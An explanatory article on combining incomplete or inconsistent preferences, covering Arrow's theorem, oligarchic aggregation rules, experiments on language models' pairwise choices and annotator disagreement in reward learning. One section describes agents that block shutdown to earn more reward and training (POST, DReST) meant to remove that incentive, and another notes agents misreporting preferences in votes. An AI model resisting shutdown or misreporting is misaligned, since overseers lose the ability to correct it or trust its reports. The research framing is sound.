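# Combining incomplete and inconsistent preferences among AI agents or a developer's stakeholders

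## Preferences, gaps in preferences, and ways of combining them

Social choice theory studies how a group turns its members' preferences, votes or judgments into one decision. Nicolas de Condorcet and Jean-Charles de Borda pioneered it in 18th-century France, and the economist Kenneth Arrow gave it its modern form in 1951. Condorcet had studied one voting method, but Arrow considered all possible methods and showed that none satisfies all of a short list of reasonable conditions, as the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Social Choice Theory* recounts.

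Arrow assumed that each member of a group can compare every pair of options and ranks them consistently. That assumption may fail when several AI agents working together have to settle on one plan, or when a developer consults many people about how a model should behave. Some members may be unable to say which of two options is better, or their own choices may conflict. It is then unclear how much of the standard theory still applies, and whether the group can reach consistent decisions at all.

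An AI assistant that is asked about the safe dose of a prescription drug could follow one of three policies. Under policy x, it answers in full. Under y, it gives the range printed on the leaflet and refers the user to a pharmacist. Under z, it gives no number.

### Rankings, gaps and cycles

A person strictly prefers x to y, written x ≻ y, if she regards x as better. She is indifferent between them, written x ~ y, if she regards them as equally good. She regards x as at least as good as y if either is true. Her preferences are complete if, for every pair of options, she strictly prefers one or is indifferent. If neither is true of some pair, she is undecided about that pair and her preferences are incomplete.

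Transitivity requires that if x is at least as good as y, and y at least as good as z, then x is at least as good as z. Acyclicity is weaker and only rules out loops of strict preference, such as x ≻ y, y ≻ z and z ≻ x. Someone who prefers x to y and y to z, but cannot rank x against z, violates transitivity without having a cycle.

Preferences can form a loop even when each comparison seems reasonable. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Preferences* (2006) gives the example of someone choosing among three boxes of Christmas ornaments, each with a red, a green and a blue ball. Box 1 has a nicer red ball than box 2, box 2 a nicer green ball than box 3, and box 3 a nicer blue ball than box 1. In each comparison the other two colours are equally attractive, so the person prefers box 1 to box 2, box 2 to box 3, and box 3 to box 1. The usual objection to such preferences is that they leave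 a person open to exploitation. Suppose a stamp collector has a loop over three stamps and will pay 10 cents for each swap to a stamp she prefers. After three swaps she has her original stamp and is 30 cents poorer. The argument assumes that for every swap there is some sum she would pay, whatever swaps came before.

A more ordinary source of gaps is judging options by several criteria. In Heitzig's *Social Choice Under Incomplete, Cyclic Preferences*, a person counts one option as at least as good as another only if it is so on every criterion. Suppose Mira ranks the three policies x, y, z by helpfulness and y, z, x by safety, since she thinks a user who gets no number may guess. She prefers y to z because y ranks above z on both criteria. But x ranks first on helpfulness and last on safety, so she is undecided between x and each of the others, even though each criterion ranks all three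 policies. Any transitive ranking with gaps over a finite set of options can arise this way, from no more criteria than there are options.

Some gaps in a person's preferences close when the person learns more or thinks longer, and there may be one way for a gap to close or several. Other gaps may never close. For example, some people may never be able to say whether they would rather lose the pyramids of Giza or the giant panda.

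### Indifferent, undecided, or never asked

A record may show no preference between policies x and y because the member finds them equally good, because she is undecided, or because nobody asked her to compare them.

Recording indifference as a preference can change the group's decision. *On the Elicitation of Weak Preferences* (Gerasimou, 2021) describes a community choosing between planting trees and building a playground. Anna prefers the trees, while Basel and Cora are indifferent. If a survey makes each of them name one project, Basel and Cora may both name the playground, which then wins 2 to 1 even though nobody prefers it and Anna thinks it is worse. If the survey lets people tick both boxes, the trees win.

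Indifference of this kind seems to be common. Gerasimou let 138 people choose as many options as they liked from each of 50 small sets of gift-card pairs, and paid them in a way that gave an indifferent person no reason to hide the indifference. For 100 of them, a single ranking accounted for at least 70% of their choices, and 83% of those 100 treated at least one pair of options as equally good. But the design assumes that people have complete preferences, so a subject who chose two options because she could not compare them would be counted as indifferent.

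The distinction matters in practice because members with these two attitudes can want different things from the group. According to Heitzig, saying "x and y are equally desirable to me" can be a vote to treat the two alike, so that both are acceptable or neither is. An undecided member may instead want to leave the decision to members who know more or care more. But undecided members can also care a great deal. Mira, for example, may find x and y hard to compare because drug safety matters so much to her.

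A preference may be missing from a survey because the survey did not record it or because the member does not have one. Terzopoulou (2020), in *Incomplete Opinions in Collective Decision Making*, points out that most users of a travel site will not have an opinion on all of its 28 million listings, and that some hotels may not be comparable with one another. Researchers have mostly handled incomplete records by considering every way of filling in the blanks and finding which options could win under at least one of them. This makes sense if the member has a complete opinion that the researcher has not seen. If she is undecided, every way of filling in the blank gives her a preference she does not have.

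### The small-improvement test

One way to tell indifference from indecision is to improve one of the options slightly. Let x⁺ be policy x with a clearer layout, and suppose Mira agrees that x⁺ is better than x but still cannot say that it is better than y. If she found x and y equally good, she should find x⁺ better than y. So she does not find x and y equally good, and since she prefers neither to the other, she is undecided between them.

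Philosophers have used this argument widely, and Joseph Raz applied it to a choice between successful careers as a lawyer and as a clarinettist. *Small amendment arguments* (Van Hees, Jitendranath and Luttens, 2024) shows that the argument is valid if and only if the person's preferences over the three options satisfy the part of transitivity by which x⁺ ≻ x and x ~ y imply x⁺ ≻ y. Someone can reject this inference without having cyclic preferences, by holding that x⁺ is better than x but that y is exactly as good as each of them. People who cannot perceive small differences come close to this. Nobody can taste one extra grain of sugar in a cup of coffee, yet a cup with 999 grains tastes quite unlike a cup with none.

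Van Hees and colleagues also give a version with a weaker assumption, which is only that if a person judges each option in a chain to be at least as good as the next, they do not strictly prefer the last option to the first. This rules out holding x ~ y and y ~ x⁺ together with x⁺ ≻ x. Under this assumption, the test reveals a gap somewhere among the three options, though not always between x and y. Gustafsson (2013) raises a different objection, that some of the comparisons may be indeterminate, with no fact about whether x⁺ is better than y, in which case the argument fails. The test is therefore best read as strong evidence against indifference for anyone whose other judgments chain together in the usual way. It also requires asking the member a further question, which a developer working from an old data set may no longer be able to do.

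### Choosing from a menu

A menu is the set of options up for decision on one occasion. With complete and transitive preferences, every menu contains an option at least as good as all the others. Mira's menu {x, y, z} has no such option, because she cannot compare x with y or z. An option is undominated if she prefers no other option on the menu to it. She prefers y to z, so only x and y are undominated. A finite menu has at least one undominated option if the preferences contain no cycle. With the cycle x ≻ y ≻ z ≻ x, another option is preferred to each one, so none is undominated.

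Choice consistency, which economists call the weak axiom of revealed preference (WARP), is a condition on what people pick. For someone who picks a single option each time, it requires that removing options she did not pick leaves her choice unchanged. For example, if she picks y from {x, y, z}, she must also pick y from {x, y} and from {y, z}.

Violations are not always mistakes, since the options offered can be informative. A guest who would rather stay for tea than go home may leave if the host offers a choice of tea or cocaine, because the offer changes the guest's view of the host.

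Inconsistent choices can also come from gaps in preferences. Suppose Mira prefers y to z, is undecided between x and each of the others, and picks on a whim when undecided. She takes x from {x, y}, y from {y, z}, and z from {x, z}. No ranking could produce these three choices, so an observer would conclude that her preferences are cyclic, even though only the choice of y over z reflects a preference. Had her whims always favoured x, her choices would have matched the complete ranking x over y over z and hidden the gaps. Danan (2005), in *Towards a Positive Economic Theory of Indecisiveness*, makes the general point that choices reveal preferences straightforwardly only if one already assumes completeness. But Eliaz and Ok (2006), in *Indifference or indecisiveness?*, showed that an observer may be able to tell indifference from indecisiveness by choices alone, given a weaker axiom in place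 of WARP.

### Condorcet's cycle and Arrow's theorem

Suppose three members vote on policies x, y and z, each with a complete and transitive ranking. The first ranks x over y over z, the second y over z over x, and the third z over x over y. The group compares the policies two at a time and follows the majority on each pair.

| Vote | First member | Second member | Third member | Result |
|---|---|---|---|---|
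| x against y | x | y | x | x wins 2 to 1 |
| y against z | y | y | z | y wins 2 to 1 |
| z against x | x | z | z | z wins 2 to 1 |

This is a Condorcet cycle. Nobody in the group has cyclic preferences, yet the group does, and whichever policy it adopts, two of the three members would rather have a particular other one. (All three members here have a view on every pair. With undecided members one must also settle whether a majority means more votes for than against or more than half of everyone.)

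If every combination of rankings is equally likely, such cycles become more probable as the numbers of members and options grow, but even small departures from that assumption can make them much rarer. Cycles cannot occur if the options fall on a line and each member likes them less the further they lie from her favourite. The third member's ranking doesn't fit this pattern when the drug policies are ordered from permissive to restrictive, because it puts the compromise y below both extremes.

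Arrow asked whether some rule other than majority voting could avoid the problem. His conditions on a rule are these:

- It accepts any combination of complete and transitive rankings from the members.
- If every member prefers one option to another, so does the group.
- The group's verdict on a pair depends only on how members rank that pair.
- No member is a dictator, someone whose strict preferences always become the group's.

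By Arrow's theorem, no rule satisfying these conditions always produces a complete and transitive group ranking when there are at least two members and at least three options. Majority voting satisfies all four conditions but can produce cycles. Other versions of the theorem cover undecided members.

The condition on pairs is the one most people are inclined to drop, and almost all familiar voting methods for three or more options violate it. Under the Borda count, each member gives one point to her last choice, two to the choice above it, and so on, and the group ranks options by total points. In one example with fifteen members and four options, z leads x by 52 points to 51. One member then reorders her list, still keeping x above z, and x now leads z by 52 to 51. The group's ranking of x and z has reversed, even though no member changed her own ranking of the two.

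There is a case, though, for letting a group's preference between two options depend on the rest of its members' rankings. *Escaping Arrow's Theorem* (Holliday and Kelley, 2022) compares Condorcet's profile with one in which two members rank x over y over z and the third ranks y over x over z. The votes on x against y are the same in both. In the second profile, it is reasonable for the group to prefer x to y. In Condorcet's, the three policies occupy symmetrical positions, so a rule that treats members alike and options alike, and avoids cycles, has to leave all three tied or unranked. Arrow's condition requires the group to rank x against y the same way in both profiles.

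### What a consistent group decision can be

The demand for a complete and transitive ranking is the strictest reading of consistency, and a group may not need that much.

The group could accept a ranking with gaps. The simplest rule that allows gaps puts one option above another only if every member does. It never produces a cycle, but on Condorcet's profile it ranks nothing, so it rules out none of the three policies. Rules that rank more are limited by a result Allan Gibbard proved in 1969. If the group's strict preferences must be transitive but its ties need not be, Arrow's other conditions allow only oligarchies. In an oligarchy, some set of members decides whenever they agree, and any one of them who strictly prefers one option to another can stop the group from strictly preferring the reverse. Replacing the ties with gaps doesn't change the strict preferences, so the result also applies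 to rankings with gaps. The oligarchy may include everyone, as under the unanimity rule, but then every member has a veto.

A group could also choose from each menu without ranking the options, as in Heitzig's approach. His rules select a set of acceptable options from every menu, and the group then picks one at random or lets somebody choose. Under one of his conditions, a majority's objection doesn't rule out an option if a chain of similar objections leads from the option the majority prefers back to the original one. This makes all three policies in Condorcet's profile acceptable.

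A weaker notion of group decision helps only if it also gives up some consistency among the group's choices. Suppose the group chooses x from the full menu. If y then becomes unavailable, z beats x by 2 to 1. Choosing z by majority would violate choice consistency, because the group would have changed its choice after losing only an option it hadn't chosen. A group that picks one option from every menu and never violates choice consistency behaves as if it had a complete ranking without ties, and Arrow's theorem applies to that ranking.

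### Agents voting and developers judging

When AI agents decide among themselves, they combine their reported preferences with a voting method, for which rankings are a natural input. Agents may misreport, and Terzopoulou, whose framework covers agents "whether human or artificial", notes that allowing incomplete reports gives them more ways to do so. An agent that must rank everything can only reverse its true views, while one that may leave gaps can also hide a view it holds or invent one it lacks.

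A developer who combines people's judgments about an assistant is closer to what economists call a social planner, someone who evaluates the options on behalf of everyone concerned. Amartya Sen argued that a planner may, and sometimes must, use more than rankings, such as comparisons of how much each person stands to gain or lose. This extra information would give a developer a way around Arrow's theorem that rankings alone do not. Arrow himself thought comparisons of utility between people had no meaning. A developer who relies on them has to decide how much weight to give one respondent's wish for a full answer against another's fear of an overdose.

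## Whether AI systems and stakeholders have incomplete or inconsistent preferences

Most evidence about the preferences of AI systems comes from asking large language models, the systems behind chatbots and most AI agents, to choose between two options. The answers depend a good deal on whether the model is allowed to decline and on which option is listed first.

### Forced choices

In *Utility Engineering*, Mazeika, Yin and colleagues (2025) tested 23 models on 500 outcomes, which were short descriptions of possible states of the world, such as "You receive a pet parrot". Each prompt asked the model to choose between two outcomes by replying with only "A" or "B". They repeated the questions, swapped the order of the outcomes, and combined the answers into a probability that the model picks one outcome over the other.

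They then fitted a utility model to these probabilities. It treats the utility of each outcome as a random draw from a normal distribution with mean μ and variance σ², so that

P(x ≻ y) = Φ((μx − μy) / √(σx² + σy²)),

where Φ is the cumulative distribution function of the standard normal distribution. The further apart the means, the more lopsided the choice. If the fitted utilities also predict choices that the researchers held back, a single ranking describes the model's answers well. These predictions improved with model size. Cycles became rarer too, and in the largest models they made up less than 1% of sampled triples. A model that answered by coin flip would produce a cycle in a quarter of all triples, since two of the eight possible patterns of answers are cycles.

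Newer models show the same regularity. In *When Preferences Fail to Become Incentives* (2026), seven models chose between outcomes in four domains, such as animals and public policy. Utilities fitted to some of these choices predicted 94.4% of the held-back ones on average, and at least 88.9% for every model and domain.

Mazeika and colleagues measure completeness by how confidently a model picks one of two outcomes when the question is repeated and the outcomes are presented in both orders. They call this a proxy, and it tracks decisiveness. The prompt allowed only two answers, so no model could leave a pair unranked.

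A forced-choice test requires an AI agent to pick an option from every pair, even if it is undecided about all of them. If the agent picks at random, it looks noisy or indifferent. If it always picks the option listed first, and each pair is shown in both orders, its answers cancel out and it looks exactly indifferent. If it follows a fixed rule, such as picking the shorter text, it looks as if it has a complete ranking. Forced choice therefore cannot show that an agent's preferences are complete.

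Models sometimes choose an option by its position. On pairs without a clear favourite, GPT-4o often picked "A" whichever outcome it stood for, and Claude 3.5 Sonnet strongly favoured "B". Mazeika and colleagues argue that models express indifference this way, because counting such answers as 50–50 made the fitted utilities better at predicting held-out choices. But a model that was undecided rather than indifferent would get the same 50–50 label. The utility model can also accommodate some incomplete preferences, since an outcome whose utility has a very large variance comes out near 50–50 against outcomes with quite different mean utilities.

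### The effect of option order

Averaging over both orders removes a bias towards one position, but it can hide how unstable the answers are. Wasson, Song and colleagues (2026), in *Do large language models rank moral values?*, therefore tested each order separately. They gave five models, including GPT-5.2 and Gemini 2.5 Flash, pairs of short scenes in which someone violates a moral principle, such as fairness, loyalty or care for others' physical well-being, and asked which violation was morally worse. The seven principles make 21 pairs, and each model compared all 21 at six levels of severity and in both orders. This gave 12 sets of 21 comparisons per model, or 60 sets in total. The researchers recorded the probability that the model gave to "1" and to "2" as the start of its reply, rather than sampling answers.

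In 36 of the 60 sets, the more probable answers fit a single ranking. Only 8 sets passed a stricter test that required a probability of at least 90% on every pair, and 6 of those came from GPT-5.2.

Choosing by coin flip between each of the 21 pairs of seven options would produce a ranking only about once in 400 tries, so the models' answers have a lot of structure. The result also conflicts less with the earlier one than it seems to, because seven options contain 35 triples and a cycle in any one of them rules out a ranking. If 1% of triples were cycles, up to 35% of seven-option sets could fail to produce a ranking, and here 40% did.

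The order of the two scenes made a larger difference. Swapping them changed the ranking, or where no ranking fitted, in 26 of 30 comparisons. In one comparison, Grok put physical harm at the top of its list of wrongs in one order and second from the bottom in the other. GPT-5.2 was the most stable, with no change in three of its six comparisons.

When Wasson and colleagues averaged each model's 12 sets, the averages for four of the five models fitted a ranking, and the four rankings were nearly alike. Yet for GPT-5.2, DeepSeek and Grok, the averaged ranking matched none of the sets that went into it. An AI agent that votes on a plan sees the options in one order, so its vote comes from a single prompt rather than an average over prompts. A group of agents may therefore vote less consistently than the averaged results suggest.

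A model might also switch among several transitive rankings, but this would still constrain its choices. If it always picks x over y and y over z, every ranking it uses has x above z, so it must always pick x over z. Only 13 of the 60 sets met all the constraints of this kind. *Multiple latent orderings better predict language model preferences* (2026) nevertheless argues that several rankings predict models' choices better than one does. Both findings can be right, because a mixture of rankings may improve predictions without fitting the choices exactly.

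### Improving one of the options

If a model prefers A to B, it should also prefer an improved version of A to B. Ajayi, Chowdhury and Lazar (2026), in *Incoherent Values?*, tested this with 100 outcomes from Mazeika and colleagues' list, each with three weaker and three stronger variants. The researchers compared all seven versions of each outcome with 30 fixed statements, running each comparison 20 times, half in each order. A model should never pick an outcome less often as it improves.

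Across 16 model configurations, an average of 59.5% of the resulting curves met that standard. The share ranged from 10.1% for a version of GLM-4.5 not trained as an assistant to 80.1% for Claude Opus 4.6 with reasoning switched on. Models that directly compared two steps of the same ladder picked the better one 97.3% of the time, so the steps themselves did not cause the failures.

Reasoning before answering raised the scores of all three sizes of GPT-5.4, and it helped the smallest most, from 25.3% to 58.2%. But the score of the assistant version of GLM-4.5 fell with reasoning, from 79.5% to 70.7%. Larger models didn't always score higher, since GPT-5.4-Mini outscored the full GPT-5.4 both with and without reasoning.

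Ajayi and colleagues interpret a failure as intransitivity, meaning that the model prefers A to B and the improved A to A, but B to the improved A. But a curve also fails if the model picks A over B 90% of the time before an improvement and 85% after it, even though the model still usually prefers the improved A to B. So at most 40.5% of curves, the share that failed, contain a true reversal. An undecided model could also fail without having cyclic preferences if it decides each comparison arbitrarily, as Mira did.

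High scores also need careful interpretation, because a flat curve never falls and so passes the test. Opus 4.6's average curves were notably flat, and with reasoning on, it had the smallest share of statistically reliable trends of any configuration. The meaning of a flat curve depends on its height. A model that picks an outcome almost always or almost never may treat the improvement as too small to matter. A model that keeps picking the outcome half the time as it improves responds as an undecided agent would in the small-improvement test.

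### Letting models decline to choose

Mazeika and colleagues also reported that GPT-4o's choices implied different values for human lives in different countries. Khan, Casper and Hadfield-Menell (2025), in *Randomness, Not Representation*, asked the same model to compare 11 countries on two rating scales. On a four-point scale without a midpoint, it favoured some countries over others. On a five-point scale with "No preference" in the middle, it chose the midpoint for every pair.

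In *Mind the Gap*, Mahajan, Kendiukhov and colleagues (2026) offered 24 models two neutral answers, "Equal Preference" and "Depends", which roughly correspond to indifference and indecision. When asked to compare 16 values in the abstract, such as truthfulness and privacy, the models gave a neutral answer between 48.2% and 100% of the time. Qwen-3-8B mostly answered "Depends", while Gemma-3-4B chose "Equal Preference" in about 70% of cases.

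Missing detail in the question may contribute to "depends" answers but can't fully explain them, because variants of Mistral-3-8B also gave neutral answers to nearly all of the detailed dilemmas in the study.

Neutral answers could also come from training. Developers train models to avoid value judgments, and *Critical Acclaim Orientation in Large Language Models* (2026) argues that forced choices reveal leanings that hedged answers conceal. GPT-4o's "No preference" between countries may be a trained reply, or the model may value all lives equally. Mahajan and colleagues' results suggest that neutral answers are more than a trained habit. When they built a model's ranking of values using only the pairs on which it had taken a side, the ranking agreed better with the model's forced choices in the dilemmas. For Llama-3.1-405B, the rank correlation rose from about 0.2 to about 0.7. Neutral answers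 seem to mark pairs on which a forced answer carries little information, whether the model is indifferent or undecided.

According to *AI Agents and Hard Choices* (2025), behaviour alone cannot establish that two options are incommensurable, meaning that neither is better and they are not equal. A language model can call a choice hard, but it is difficult to tell whether it weighed any values. To use a voting rule, researchers would only need to know whether an agent's answer about two options stays the same across prompts and responds to improvements in either option, both of which they can observe.

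An agent that votes on a user's behalf must also recognise gaps in the user's preferences. In *Preference Reasoning under Indeterminacy in Large Language Models*, Hosseini, Khanna and Wang (2026) gave four models sets of preferences that left some comparisons open. The models did much worse on questions where the correct answer was that the preferences didn't settle the matter. When neither of two bundles was better item by item, all four models almost always favoured the one with the best single item, usually without mentioning that they were assuming this made it better. They did so even when the favoured bundle had one item and the other had 20. When comparing single pairs, Claude 4.5 Sonnet and Gemini 2.5 Pro tended to give a preference where the stated preferences implied none, while GPT-5.2 often reported a gap where they did imply one.

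### Agents trained to have gaps

Some researchers want AI agents to have incomplete preferences. An agent that achieves more the longer it runs has a reason to resist shutdown. The philosopher Elliott Thornley and his co-authors would remove that reason by training agents to satisfy POST (Preferences Only Between Same-Length Trajectories). *Revisiting the shutdown problem* (2026) defines this as having a preference between two histories only if they have the same length.

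Suppose an agent can earn 5 points if it allows a shutdown after ten steps, or 8 points if it blocks the shutdown and runs for twenty. An agent that maximises points will block the shutdown. A POST agent prefers 9 points to 8 over twenty steps, but it has no preference between either of these and 5 points over ten steps. By the small-improvement test, it is undecided between the short and long histories rather than indifferent.

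The training method uses a reward called DReST (Discounted Reward for Same-Length Histories). The agent earns less when it keeps repeating histories of the same length, so it does best by varying the length and pursuing its goal well within each one. Cullen and colleagues, who developed the reward, score agents on Neutrality, which is highest when the agent is equally likely to bring about each available length, and Usefulness, which reflects how well it pursues its goal given the length. *Revisiting the shutdown problem* recounts that the trained agents came close to the maximum on both in gridworlds (small simulated grids that an agent moves around in).

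It is less clear that these agents lack a preference. The reward pays them to randomise, so an agent with a complete ranking that cared only about its total reward would randomise too. Neutrality also removes just one source of resistance. An agent might still block a shutdown as a side effect of something it prefers among histories of equal length. Success in gridworlds is also weak evidence about language-model agents, which face far more varied situations. (The further worry that others can exploit an agent with gaps belongs to the debate on money pumps.)

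If a group voted on when its members should stop running, any POST agents in it would have no preference to report, and would vote at random if the ballot forced them to choose.

### Disagreement among annotators

Developers collect people's preferences much as researchers collect those of models. Annotators see two responses to a prompt and pick the better one. In reinforcement learning from human feedback, the common training method, a reward model then learns to give each response a single score.

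*The Representation-Rationalizability Tradeoff in Reward Learning* (Dong, Yu and Poupart, 2026) shows that annotators who are each consistent can together produce judgments that no reward score fits. Suppose two thirds of judgments favour response 1 over 2, two thirds favour 2 over 3, and two thirds favour 3 over 1. In the standard reward model, a two-thirds majority corresponds to a score difference of ln 2 (about 0.69). The three differences around the loop must add up to zero, but matching these majorities would require them to add up to 2.08. The closest fit gives all three responses the same score, just as it would if the annotators were indifferent between them.

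Dong and colleagues also measured how far pooled human judgments of jokes, sushi and chatbot answers were from fitting any single score. The mismatch grew as they let the reward model distinguish more finely between responses. It reflects more than Condorcet cycles, because it also arises when the majorities form a ranking but no single score can account for their sizes.

An annotator can also contradict herself. Dong and colleagues model each annotator as having a complete set of utilities, with random noise in each judgment. She picks the response with the higher utility with probability 1/(1 + e^(−d)), where d is the difference in utility. If d is 0, she picks each response half the time and contradicts herself half the time when asked again. If d is 1, she picks the better response 73% of the time and contradicts herself 39% of the time when asked again. An undecided annotator who picks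 at random would also contradict herself half the time.

If a data set has only one judgment per pair, it cannot show whether annotators disagree with each other or contradict themselves. To measure both, a developer has to ask several people about the same pair and repeat some questions to the same person. Separating indifference from indecision requires offering "equally good" and "cannot compare" as different answers. The developer then still has to decide how training should count ties.

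Individual people's choices seem fairly consistent after allowing for noise. Wasson and colleagues cite studies that found human choices transitive under suitable models of random variation, most recently in moral judgment, although the order of presentation sways people's moral judgments too. But transitivity in forced choices is little evidence that preferences are complete, in people as in language models.

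### Whether human values are incommensurable

The case that people have incomplete preferences therefore rests largely on an argument about values. Zhi-Xuan, Carroll and colleagues (2024) argue in *Beyond Preferences in AI Alignment* that people construct their preferences from reasons and values, and that those values may have no common scale. Someone may be willing to trade one value off against another in a narrow task but not in general. A reward function cannot represent incomplete preferences because it gives every option a number, so any two options are either ranked or equal.

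Allowing for noise in people's choices does not solve the problem. Suppose Mira picks policies x and y equally often when choosing between them. She picks x⁺, a version of x with a clearer layout, over x 95% of the time, but over y only half the time. A common model of noisy choice makes the probability of choosing an option proportional to the exponential of its utility. No assignment of utilities in this model fits all three of Mira's choice rates, because the first requires x and y to have the same utility, and the model then predicts that she will pick x⁺ over y as often as she picks it over x.

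Zhi-Xuan and colleagues list utilities with several components among the alternatives. Mira judges the policies by helpfulness and safety, and her answers make sense if each criterion has its own score. The clearer layout makes x⁺ better than x, but x⁺ is still less safe than y.

People have to choose between such values when they act, but a choice made under pressure does not necessarily reveal a weighting they would accept in other situations. The argument shows that gaps in preferences are possible and that an ordinary reward model would miss them, but it does not show that they are common. Gaps may be rare when annotators compare two summaries for accuracy but common when they compare answers about drug doses.

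Zhi-Xuan and colleagues conclude that developers should align an assistant with standards suited to its role rather than with pooled preferences, and that all relevant stakeholders should negotiate and agree on those standards. This may avoid some comparisons that people cannot make. Stakeholders who disagree about the standards, or cannot rank them, would still need a way to decide.

Language models and annotators therefore pose different problems for collective decisions. The best-documented problems in language models are inconsistent preferences across prompts and frequent neutral answers, which may express either indifference or indecision. Among annotators, the best-documented problem is disagreement between people. The evidence that an individual's preferences have gaps is more philosophical than experimental.

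## Arrow's theorem when individuals are undecided or inconsistent

Arrow's theorem assumes that every member of a group has a complete and transitive ranking. It still limits rules that allow undecided members or members with inconsistent choices, because those rules must also work when every member has such a ranking. If a rule respects unanimity, treats each pair of options separately and always gives the group a complete and transitive ranking, then the same member dictates in all those cases. Allowing more kinds of members therefore can't solve the problem by itself. It may help to relax the requirements on the group's result, either by letting its ranking have gaps too or by accepting group choices that no ranking could produce.

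### The unanimity rule

The simplest rule that lets the group's ranking have gaps is the unanimity rule, which economists also call the Pareto rule. Under this rule, the group regards x as at least as good as y if and only if every member does. It therefore prefers x to y when all members do, and also when some prefer x and the rest are indifferent. If one member prefers x and another prefers y, the group leaves the pair unranked.

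Pini, Rossi and colleagues point out in *Aggregating Partially Ordered Preferences* that this rule satisfies all of Arrow's conditions. It accepts any combination of rankings, including incomplete ones. If everyone prefers x to y, so does the group, and its ranking of x and y depends only on how members compare those two. Nobody is a dictator, because any other member can block her preference by disagreeing. The group's ranking is also transitive, though it may be incomplete. If every member considers x at least as good as y, and y at least as good as z, then every member considers x at least as good as z, and so does the group.

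In Condorcet's profile, three members rank the drug-dose policies x over y over z, y over z over x, and z over x over y, and the rule gives an empty ranking. The rule can still discard options that everyone dislikes. If we add a policy w, under which the assistant makes up a dose, and all three members rank it last, then the group ranks x, y and z above w but leaves those three unranked relative to one another.

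Unanimous agreement gets rarer as the group grows. If each member is equally likely to prefer either of two options, independently of the others, three members all agree a quarter of the time, and ten members all agree about once in 500 times.

Mira is undecided between x and y, so under the unanimity rule a group that includes her cannot rank those two policies, even if everyone else prefers y. If she were indifferent, the group would prefer y. The rule therefore gives undecided members a veto, even if they would rather leave the decision to people who know more.

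One could instead ignore undecided agents and let the group prefer x to y whenever at least one agent does and none prefers y to x. But the resulting ranking may not be transitive. Endriss and Grandi (2016), in *Graph Aggregation*, give the example of two agents, one who ranks only x above y and one who ranks only y above z. Pooling their rankings puts x above y and y above z but leaves x and z unranked. Adding x above z would make the group's ranking of x and z depend on how agents rank other pairs, which Arrow's conditions forbid. If a third agent ranks only z above x, the pooled ranking is a cycle, even though no two agents disagree about any pair.

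### Oligarchies

Some rules leave fewer gaps than the unanimity rule by giving fewer people a say. Weymark proved this in 1984 for groups whose members have complete and transitive rankings of at least three options. If a rule respects unanimity, compares each pair of options separately and always produces a transitive group ranking, possibly with gaps, then the group has an oligarchy, which is a dictatorship if it has only one member. The oligarchy's members decide the group's preference when they agree, and each can veto any group preference that goes against their own.

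Condorcet's profile helps to explain why. Call a set of members decisive if the group adopts every strict preference they all share. Suppose that in a group of three, the first and third members are decisive together, and so are the first and second. In Condorcet's profile, the first and third members prefer x to y, and the first and second prefer y to z. The group therefore adopts both preferences and, by transitivity, prefers x to z. But only the first member prefers x to z, and the group's preference between x and z may depend only on how members compare those two. So the group must prefer x to z whenever the first member does and the other two prefer z to x. A further step in the proof extends this to every pair.

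The same argument shows that the members common to any two decisive sets are decisive on their own. There is therefore a smallest decisive set, the oligarchy, which is contained in all the others. The group cannot prefer x to y against the wishes of an oligarch, because the members who agreed with the group would then form a decisive set without her.

*Arrovian Juntas* (Eisermann, 2018) extends Weymark's theorem to undecided members and describes every rule that meets the conditions. An oligarch who is undecided between two options stops the group from ranking them in either direction, whereas an indifferent oligarch can pass the decision to others. In one of the paper's examples, voters 1 and 2 decide the ranking of a pair if they agree. If voter 2 is indifferent, voter 1 decides alone. If voter 1 is indifferent, voters 2 and 3 have to agree. In all other cases, the group leaves the pair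 unranked.

Eisermann also showed that every such rule for members with complete rankings extends to undecided members in exactly one way. So a designer who keeps these conditions gains no new rules by allowing members to be undecided. If the rule must also treat all members alike, then every member must be an oligarch, and by Eisermann's classification the only remaining possibility is the unanimity rule.

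When an oligarchy has several members, the group's preferences must have gaps rather than ties where members disagree. Suppose one oligarch ranks x⁺ over x over y, where x⁺ is a slightly improved version of x, and another ranks y over x⁺ over x. They disagree about how y compares with x and with x⁺. If the group treated both disagreements as ties, transitivity would make x⁺ and x equally good for the group, even though both oligarchs prefer x⁺. This is the small-improvement test applied to a group, and it shows that the group is undecided rather than indifferent.

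Arrow's theorem again implies a dictator if gaps in the group ranking behave like ties. Holliday and Kelley state this condition in terms of strict preference: if the group does not prefer x to y and does not prefer y to z, then it does not prefer x to z. When this always holds, replacing every gap with a tie gives a complete and transitive ranking with the same strict preferences, and Arrow's theorem applies to that ranking.

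A less demanding requirement is that the group's strict preferences contain no cycle. Every finite menu then has an undominated option. But vetoes remain under rules that compare each pair of options separately, treat all options alike and never count added support against an option, according to a 1977 theorem by Blau and Deb that Holliday and Kelley cite. Whenever the members are divided into no more blocs than there are options, at least one bloc can veto any group preference that its members unanimously oppose. For example, if 30 members are choosing among three policies and are divided into three blocs of ten, at least one bloc can block a preference shared by the other twenty members. If there are at least as many options as members, some individual has a veto.

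Supermajority rules illustrate this drawback. With three options, a group avoids cycles if it prefers one option to another only when more than two thirds of the members who are not indifferent between the two share that preference. With ten options, the threshold rises to more than 90%. Holliday and Kelley accept that the unanimity rule may suit small committees that value agreement, but conclude that larger groups need to relax the condition on pairs.

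The pattern extends beyond preferences. Endriss and Grandi proved general theorems about combining many kinds of relations, including judgments about which conclusion is more plausible. Under some conditions on the relation, the only rules left are oligarchies, which keep exactly what a fixed set of agents agree on, and slightly stronger conditions leave only dictatorships. A group of AI agents that pooled plausibility rankings instead of preferences could therefore face the same choice between vetoes and a dictator.

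### Requiring a clear best or worst option

Pini and colleagues call a member a weak dictator if, whenever she prefers x to y, the group either prefers x to y or leaves them unranked. Under the unanimity rule, every member is a weak dictator.

Pini and colleagues proved a version of Arrow's theorem for group rankings that may leave some pairs of options unranked. Their condition is that, for every combination of members' rankings, either all the top options (those to which the group prefers no other) or all the bottom options (those it prefers to no other) must be equally good for the group. With at least two members and at least three options, any rule that meets this condition, respects unanimity and judges each pair separately must have a weak dictator.

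Their proof tracks one option, y, as the members move it one by one from the bottom of their rankings to the top. The group's ranking starts with y at the bottom and ends with y at the top. If all bottom options must be equally good, y can never be unranked against everything else along the way, because it would then be a bottom option that the group could not compare with the others. So y must jump from the bottom to the top when one particular member moves it, and that member is a weak dictator. Under the unanimity rule, y instead becomes unranked against everything else when the first member moves it, and stays that way until the last member has moved it.

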